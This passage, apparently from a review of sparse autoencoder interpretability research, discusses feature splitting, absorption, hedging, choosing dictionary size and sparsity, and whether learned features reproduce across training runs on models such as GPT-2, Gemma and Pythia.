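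Concepts in text often differ in frequency by much more than that, so splitting and composition can start long before an SAE has learned all the rare concepts. This may be part of why Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the new latents in their larger transcoders were splits.

### Too few latents

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid losing general features can cause a different problem. An SAE with too few latents to cover every feature mixes part of an uncovered feature into the latent for a related one, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. In the worked example, the single latent was not a clean latent for p because it included a third of each specific property.

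In one experiment, an SAE with one latent was trained on two features at right angles. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the second on a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally the latent would point along the first feature and ignore the second, but it also had a component of the second, about a quarter the size of the first. Tilting the latent slightly towards the second feature increases the error on inputs with only the first, in proportion to the square of the angle. On inputs with both features, it reduces the error in proportion to the angle itself, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. Increasing the sparsity penalty did not help, because the latent fired on the same inputs with or without the tilt.

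Hedging only requires the two features to be correlated. When the second feature could occur alone but was more likely to occur with the first, the latent included some of the second under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second, however strong the penalty was.

To test for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then added 64 new latents to each. They continued training both the enlarged SAEs and copies without the new latents. If the old latents had included parts of features that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should lose those parts. They did, by more than random directions would explain. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest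 size tested. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as the dictionary grows, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. An analyst therefore can't avoid both by choosing a dictionary size. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside a large one, reduces absorption but has more hedging in its inner dictionaries.

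### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can also mix features together if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent combined its own feature with positive amounts of the features that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of those that tended not to.

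The mixtures appear because they reconstruct better. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0 of 5. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at equal sparsity, and by that standard they would have rejected the correct dictionary. In a smaller experiment with two features present on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution still moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8.

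Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. The damage from a low L0 was harder to undo. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for mixing by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap. The overlap should be greater if many latents include parts of the same features. In the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that level also did best on a benchmark that tests how well a few latents can classify text. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low, since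 public SAEs very commonly have an L0 under 100.

This could affect many results on feature splitting. The GPT-2 Small SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained all had an L0 far below 200, though 200 may not be right for a smaller model. There may also be no single correct L0. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, and the researchers recommend using the measure to rule out bad values, not to find the best one. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments, the best L0 differed by letter, and rare letters such as z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

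### Why an optimal dictionary has to split

All of these cases start from features that somebody chose. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever data it describes. The theory uses the same loss as an ordinary SAE but has no encoder. Each token's feature strengths take whatever non-negative values minimize the loss, an ideal that real SAEs approximate. A dictionary is not optimal if some small change to its strengths would lower the loss.

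For two latents, A and B, this gives a condition that can be checked by hand. For each token on which A is silent, we subtract B's average strength over all tokens from its strength on that token, then divide by the average. The result is −1 if B is also silent and higher if B is active. In an optimal dictionary, the negative of the cosine similarity between A and B must lie between the smallest and largest of these numbers.

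Let A be a latent for dogs and B a latent for labradors that fires only when A does. Whenever A doesn't fire, B doesn't either, so every number is −1. The cosine similarity must then be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for dogs and labradors if the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does.

Splitting solves this by replacing the dog latent with a latent for each breed. Absorption keeps the dog latent but stops it from firing on labradors, so it comes to represent dogs that have no latent of their own. Dorrell sees absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". The theory also explains hedging, where the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, so the dog latent has to include some of the labrador direction.

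Independent features, like the colours and shapes, pass this test because a shape latent takes its full range of strengths while "red" is inactive. Passing means only that no small change to the existing latents would lower the loss, and adding a new latent still might. The penalty makes each latent fire slightly too weakly, so one active latent leaves an error of length λ/2, and two at right angles leave an error of about 0.71λ. Dorrell shows that an extra latent can lower the loss whenever the error on some token is longer than λ/2. Any token with two different latents active exceeds this limit, so adding a latent that points along that token's vector always lowers the loss.

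With enough latents, splitting therefore continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent, apart from vectors so close to the bias that they need none. Such a dictionary would have almost no error and one active latent per token, but an analyst would learn little more from it than from a list of the data. So even if reconstruction error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, as it did for GPT-2 Small, the model may not have as many features as the dictionary has latents. The error could also keep falling for a model with a short, fixed list of features.

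Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. None of the 14 million pairs among about 3,700 of its more active latents violated it. The condition is fairly easy to meet, because B's average strength includes all the tokens where B doesn't fire and so is usually tiny. A single token on which B fires without A is normally enough. To check that the condition could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and other kinds of text. Violations increased with distance from layer 8, and they appeared on code and on French and German Wikipedia but not on English Wikipedia. Most violations were hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words fired on much of French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired.

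The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked larger groups of latents only by sampling. The theory also covers only the standard penalty, not TopK SAEs, although the toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE as well.

If the theory is right, a general latent's disappearance in a larger SAE is almost no evidence about whether the model has the general feature. Dorrell discusses this question for base64 and concludes that the split is probably not evidence that networks don't represent hierarchies. A split does show that the model's activations differ between the cases. But an analyst could get a list of breed latents either from a model with one feature for dogs and others for each breed, or from a model with features only for the breeds. The latents' directions might overlap more in the first model, because they would share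 the dog feature, but superposition makes unrelated features overlap too.

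## Is there a right dictionary size?

When a latent for dogs in a small dictionary splits into latents for breeds in a larger one, the analyst has to decide which dictionary better describes the model's features. The small one may be too coarse, or the large one may divide the model's features into pieces that the model doesn't use.

### Two views of a split

Bricken and colleagues conjectured the fine-grained view, that the narrow latents in large dictionaries are closest to the model's "true features" and small dictionaries only summarise them. On this view, the model has one direction for prose about algebra and another for prose about machine learning, and these directions are close together because they have similar uses. If this is right, a larger dictionary is always better, and only the compute needed for training limits its size.

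On the compositional view, the real features are simpler, and large dictionaries combine them into single latents, as Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. If so, adding latents beyond some size makes a dictionary worse.

Both views predict that the latents that replace a broad one will have similar directions, but they differ on whether those latents can be broken down further.

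If a model has canonical units, they are unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that none of them divides into smaller features. Leask and colleagues used stitching to show that small dictionaries are incomplete, then tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are atomic.

### Taking latents apart

Their method, the meta-SAE, is an SAE trained to reconstruct the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations, with each direction serving as one training example. If a narrow latent is a combination of simpler features, its direction should be roughly the sum of a few meta-latents (the meta-SAE's own latents) that also appear in other latents. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on their GPT-2 Small dictionary of 49,152 latents. On average, about four meta-latents were active for each direction.

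Many of the decompositions made sense to a human reader.

| Latent | Meta-latents that rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists; famous people; astronomy; Germany; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities; words starting with R; Ireland; sports leagues |
| Android | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

To check that these were not just well-chosen examples, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were latents chosen at random, so meta-latents that only identified the right general topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

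A comparison with smaller SAEs is better evidence for the compositional view. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Large dictionaries therefore seem to contain combinations of things that small dictionaries represent separately.

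But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In Einstein's case, the unexplained part might include what distinguishes him from other famous German scientists. A model with features for scientists and Germany, plus a separate feature for Einstein, could produce the same decomposition as a model with only the general features.

The meta-SAE's size was also a choice. In the earlier worked example, the latents for algebra, geometry and statistics all include a general mathematical property. A meta-SAE with one meta-latent would find a direction close to that property, but one with three could copy the latents, reconstruct them perfectly and reveal nothing they share. A meta-SAE has to be smaller than the dictionary it analyses to reveal shared parts, and which parts it reveals probably depends on how much smaller it is. The experiment shows that many latents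 in a large dictionary are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the meta-latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues say that their methods identify neither the canonical units nor the right dictionary size, and they tested only two language models.

### Waiting for the count to level off

Another way to look for a stopping point is to increase the dictionary size until the number of features in use levels off. The number leveled off in the parity experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* when the sparsity penalty was strong enough.

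The experiment did not simply count latents. It measured each latent's share, p, of the total activation over many inputs, and then calculated the entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The number of "effective features" is e to the power of H, the entropy of the latents' shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active, but there were only 5,600 effective features because many latents fired rarely.

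Rare latents add little to this count, but it would double if every latent split into two equal halves. So when the count levelled off on the parity task, the SAE had largely stopped splitting latents. The strongest penalty in the experiment was too strong and suppressed the features altogether.

Nobody knows the right penalty for a language model, and the paper acknowledges that absolute counts vary with the SAE. It recommends using these counts only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

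### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Imagine sending a model's activations to somebody who has a copy of the SAE's decoder. For each token, the sender has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out one latent from a dictionary of size D takes log₂ D bits, and its strength takes another B bits, so the message for one token has a length of roughly:

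L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary can lower L0, but each active latent takes more bits to specify. Ordinary SAE training penalizes L0 but not dictionary size. The sender also has to transmit the decoder, but only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible amount to the total description length.

The paper illustrates this with an SAE for GPT-2 Small that has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With 7 bits for each active latent's strength, describing a token takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activation values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it multiplies the bits for the latent's strength by the bits needed to identify the latent, instead of adding them. Adding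 them gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE by ignoring that it explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by comparing SAEs of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide, sparse SAEs learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes shared by several digits, which most people would probably choose as the parts of a digit.

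The same principle gives a rule for when a split is worthwhile. Suppose properties A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each property, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, so that no two are ever active at once. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two cases, counting only the bits needed to identify which latents are active.

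| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The three-latent version always has the lower L0, so a sparsity penalty always favours splitting. Its description is shorter only if A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is two and a half times as often as chance. Choosing by description length would therefore prevent some splits and allow others.

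These savings depend on encoding each latent separately. Knowing whether A and B are present is enough to work out which of the three latents is active, and vice versa, so both versions contain the same information. A code that encoded all the latents together would therefore need the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode them separately because they think people need to understand each latent independently of the others. That is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it means the shortest description is the best one for a human reader and may not match how the model divides things up.

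The analyst also has to fix the reconstruction error in advance. For the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, the formula gives about 584 bits per token with 768 latents and 1,035 with 98,304. But the larger dictionary has less than half the error of the smaller one, and description length alone can't determine whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra bits.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a related method that adds a penalty for each latent equal to its largest activation on any input. Training then determines how many latents are used, so the analyst sets penalty weights instead of a dictionary size.

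### A theory in which the features exist

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* instead assumes that a model has a fixed list of features, and works out what SAEs should find if that is true. Specifically, it assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, where K is small and the directions are different enough to tell apart.

The paper proves that if every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, no dictionary can replace such a list and reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer than K latents active at a time. Any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K to do so. Combined latents allowed fewer latents to be active in the red-triangle example because red and triangle always had the same strengths there. A red-triangle latent fixes the ratio between them, so it can't exactly reproduce an input that is strongly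 red and only weakly triangular. Real SAEs tolerate some error, so combined latents may still be good enough for them.

A further theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small for the whole list. If the SAE allows the right number of active latents, it should find the most common features first, then keep them and add rarer ones as it grows. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size m finds any feature that is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the m most common ones put together. If frequencies fall as the inverse square of a feature's rank, the theorem guarantees only about the 100 most common features for a dictionary of 10,000 latents. In the paper's simulations, SAEs found far more than that.

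The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. The persistence figures reported earlier come from these tests. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one SAE had a match in another. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. Usually about 1% of those directions matched, and at most 15%, so the overlap between SAEs isn't just a result of similar text.

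The theory's most unusual prediction is that general latents lost to splitting will return in even larger dictionaries. The researchers looked for this in latents that respond to texts beginning with the letter a. The table covers SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model and shows how often the main latent for this letter fired on texts with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
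|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, the general latent no longer covered most cases of ab, ap and as, which narrower latents covered instead. With 131,072 latents, it covered them again, and the dictionary also had separate latents for all four beginnings. The paper explains this by comparing latents to molecules made of atomic features. A small dictionary has one molecule for the whole family, a medium-sized one has molecules that each combine the general feature with a specific one, and a large one has room for the individual atoms.

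This explanation can help decide between the two views of splitting. On the fine-grained view, latents for related things should still have similar directions in a very large dictionary, because the model places those things close together. On the compositional view, the similarity should disappear once the common part has its own latent. For 22 latents that respond to an initial letter a, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072, which supports the compositional view.

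The limit on active latents also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the dictionary of 2,048 latents to 64 in the one of 32,768 and 128 in the largest. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the dip and recovery disappeared. The paper acknowledges that splitting in this case may have resulted mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Judging whether a dictionary size is right therefore requires considering L0 too.

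Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't tell us what dictionary size to stop at. The recovery theorem applies to dictionaries smaller than the true list, and nobody knows how long that list is for a real model. If Dorrell is right that an extra latent can always lower the loss, an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty would probably start splitting features again once its dictionary exceeded that length. The researchers have not yet tested their predictions on activations from a text-generating language model. Even when a true list exists, SAEs may not find it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

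### Counting the concepts instead

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also use the word "atomic", but with a different meaning. For them, an atomic unit is one that an explanation doesn't divide any further. The analyst first settles on a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. A good dictionary then meets five criteria:

- Each concept has only one latent.
- No concept is missing.
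- Each latent stands for only one concept.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

The right size is the number of concepts. A smaller dictionary has to omit or combine concepts, and a larger one has to have idle or duplicate latents. But the number of concepts depends on the level of detail the analyst chooses. For a language model, nobody has a full list of concepts to count, so Zhang and Wang rely on indirect measures.

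They applied these measures to more than 600 SAEs, focusing on the dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activation. They gave a language model a description of a latent and asked it to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activated it. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, a small difference. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (decoder cosine similarity above 0.7) as the average active latent.

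One such pair comes from an SAE with about 65,000 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text, but on the same token only seven times. However, their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its predictions. The SAE has divided one effect on the model between two latents according to context, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding.

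Sharding suggests that a dictionary can be too large for some concepts and too small for others. Duplicates build up among the latents that contribute most to reconstruction, while some rare concepts have no latent, such as certain London boroughs in the 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. No single size would fix both problems, because the training objective determines where the extra latents go.

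### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

If any single size loses either general or specific features, an SAE could be trained at several sizes at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. The main version has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

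This penalizes absorption. Suppose the innermost dictionary has a latent for a general property p but none for a more specific property c, and an input contains both as orthogonal vectors of length 1. If the general latent fires, the innermost dictionary has a squared error of 1, because it misses only c. If the general latent does not fire, so that a specific latent outside the innermost dictionary can represent both properties, the error is 2. An ordinary SAE has no such penalty because the specific latent is always available.

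The researchers showed the effect in a small model that writes children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent that fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily, which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for Lily, but its general latent still fired on the name.

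They then compared Matryoshka SAEs with other types on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the results for an L0 of 40, using the first-letter test for absorption.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better at isolating individual concepts. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their scores on most tests held steady or improved, while other types of SAE often got worse. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAEs' decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK SAEs, so the Matryoshka latents had less in common with each other.

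Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. On a small chess-playing model whose correct features are known, they did no better than the other types and were slightly worse at high L0. They also have the hedging problem described earlier.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits. Their results support this for absorption, but the analyst still chooses the nested sizes. With three sizes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the predictions much worse and the latents were harder to interpret. The method gives no reason to think that a model's general concepts should fit into the first 2,048 latents, or that five is the right number of levels of detail.

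### Choosing a size for the task

Since there is no right dictionary size, analysts can follow the advice of Leask and colleagues and try several. An analyst looking for a rare concept needs a large dictionary. Someone who wants a single latent to detect a broad property may do better with a smaller dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE. For explaining activations to a person, description length is a reasonable criterion once the analyst has decided how much error is acceptable.

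Following this advice can mean training and evaluating a range of SAEs, and it requires a way to measure success. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption persists across dictionary sizes, so an analyst who needs a reliable detector should check the chosen latent against labelled examples. This isn't possible for concepts that nobody has thought to label, which are often the ones researchers hope SAEs will reveal.

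A size that works well for one task is not evidence that the model has that many features. Two analysts with different tasks could both be right to choose different dictionary sizes, such as 4,000 and 400,000 latents. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but they think training larger SAEs is unlikely to find them.

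## Do repeated runs find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, set by a seed that has nothing to do with the model under study. So if latents correspond to features that the model has, repeating the training with a new seed should produce most of the same latents. Researchers have run this test many times since 2023, and the share of latents that recur has ranged from under 2% to over 90%.

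### Two transformers compared

Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, changing the model's seed as well as the SAE's, and found that latents matched much better than neurons did. They took this agreement as a sign that the latents were "real", or at least reproducible, since a latent that appears in two separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one run. One would also expect such agreement if models literally stored a finite list of features in superposition. Some latents recurred so reliably that the team used them to check for training problems. If a dictionary had no latent for base64, for example, the training had probably gone wrong.

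Latents that fire on the same tokens don't always have the same effect on the output. One pair had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the next-token prediction were negatively correlated. Both fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both strongly increased the probability of the full stop that follows. Their effects differed on thousands of tokens that were unlikely to come next, which probably doesn't matter. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that did come next, latents that fired together usually had similar effects.

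About half of the latents had a correlation below 0.72 with their closest match. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the two SAEs might have split the same features differently, or that the two transformers might have learned different features. Their experiment changed both the model and the SAE, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

### One model, two seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed.

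The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings matched it to the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Most latents either had a close copy in the other SAE or were "orphans", paired with a largely unrelated latent. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B model shared 30%.

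A latent missing from one rerun might still appear in another, so the researchers trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

SAEs shared fewer latents between runs when they had larger dictionaries or allowed more latents to be active, and more when they were trained longer. TopK SAEs shared fewer latents than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, including the one by Leask and colleagues, found that more than 90% of latents had a counterpart.

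Orphans were harder to interpret on average, but some were as clear as any shared latent. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a description of this latent predicted with 87% accuracy where it would fire. The latent's partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. An analyst who trained only the other SAE might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish these citations.

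Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so different starting weights lead to different solutions. This explains why the runs disagree, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a definite list of features, because training could miss such a list or there could be no list to find.

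### The case for consistency

*Position* is more optimistic and argues that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a goal and report it routinely. If a latent disappears when researchers retrain the SAE, they can't replicate findings about it and have to start interpreting again. Agreement also matters when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary, because outsiders can't check the latents against that data.

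*Position* reports that TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reach a consistency of 0.80. This number and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model measure different things. *Position* pairs the decoder directions one to one and averages the similarity over all pairs, ignoring sign, with no threshold and without considering the encoder. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, this measure would give 0.69, while Paulo and Belrose would count none of the pairs as shared. An average of 0.80 could also come from a dictionary in which 60% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.575, and then at most 60% would count as shared. Even two dictionaries of random directions this size, in a space of 768 dimensions, would score about 0.15, because each direction has thousands of possible partners.

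The studies also used different layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of text. *Position* tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is what an SAE can achieve with tuning rather than a typical result.

The paper also tested whether similar directions have similar meanings. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and another rated from 1 to 10 how closely the descriptions in each pair agreed. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the dictionary, had an average rating of 8.3, compared with 1.7 for pairs with a similarity of about 0.1.

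Agreement was much higher for latents that fired often. Latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. This is a problem for anyone using SAEs to find rare behaviour in a model, since the relevant latents are probably the least reproducible.

*Position* also disagrees with Paulo and Belrose about which type of SAE is more consistent. In its experiments, TopK was more consistent than ReLU. One reason may be that its ReLU SAEs had more latents that rarely fired, which lowered their average consistency.

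### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent from one reappears in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how likely each latent is to reappear, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For every latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such a match and unstable if at most 5% did.

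The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% reappeared in some runs but not others.

Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", while some stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or phrases like "so as to". A language model wrote descriptions of the latents, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart 88% of the time, though it was tested on just 100 latents.

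The researchers then removed latents at random. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions were only slightly worse when it ran on that reconstruction. Removing a quarter as many stable latents made both much worse. The removed unstable latents fired more often in total, so their rarity can't explain the difference. The test doesn't cover the 38% of latents between stable and unstable, and an average over all tokens could hide a latent that matters a great deal on the few tokens where it fires.

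As the researchers increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, although the share of stable latents was still rising slowly.

The share of unstable latents varied greatly by layer. It was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents for layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 47% were unstable. Results from one layer of one model are therefore a poor guide to stability elsewhere.

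The paper also compares types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2. Hierarchical TopK trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
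| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately at a similar sparsity, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents is about as accurate as the ReLU SAE with 91, yet it has many more unstable latents. Allowing more active latents made TopK SAEs more accurate but less stable, which could be a problem for anyone following Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice to raise L0.

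Finally, the researchers trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Latents from the random network also often scored highly on how well they could be described in words, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. Stability therefore depends at least partly on what a network learned, not only on the SAE or the text.

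### The same region, divided differently

The unstable latents were individually unpredictable, but across runs their directions lay mostly within the same subspace, a flat region of activation space such as a plane through the origin. Two runs can cover the same subspace with different latents, just as two people can draw different grids on the same sheet of paper.

To test this, the researchers took the directions along which the unstable latents in one SAE varied most. These directions accounted for the unstable latents in other SAEs almost as well as for those in the original. But the unstable latents spanned the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, by an entropy calculation like the one used to count effective features, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Two runs could share a subspace that large and still represent very different concepts within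 it.

A synthetic example shows how a shared subspace could produce unstable latents. The researchers created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in arbitrary directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Many different sets of directions in a crowded plane can reconstruct the data about equally well, so the starting weights determine which set the SAE learns.

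The 20 features in the plane were as real as the other 80, and the researchers could recover some of them. They chose data points on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted everything the other latents had contributed. Each remainder should be close to a single feature from the plane, and sorting the remainders into 20 clusters gave directions much closer to the true ones. This required knowing how many features to look for, and nobody knows that number for a language model. The recovered directions also didn't improve the SAE's reconstruction, so ordinary training wouldn't favor them. An SAE can therefore fail to find a definite list of features that a better method could recover from the data.

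The same instability could also arise in a model without such a list. For example, if part of the activation space holds a continuous quantity, different runs may place their latents at different points along it. The researchers claim only that a shared subspace is one way unstable latents can arise.

### Predicting which latents come back

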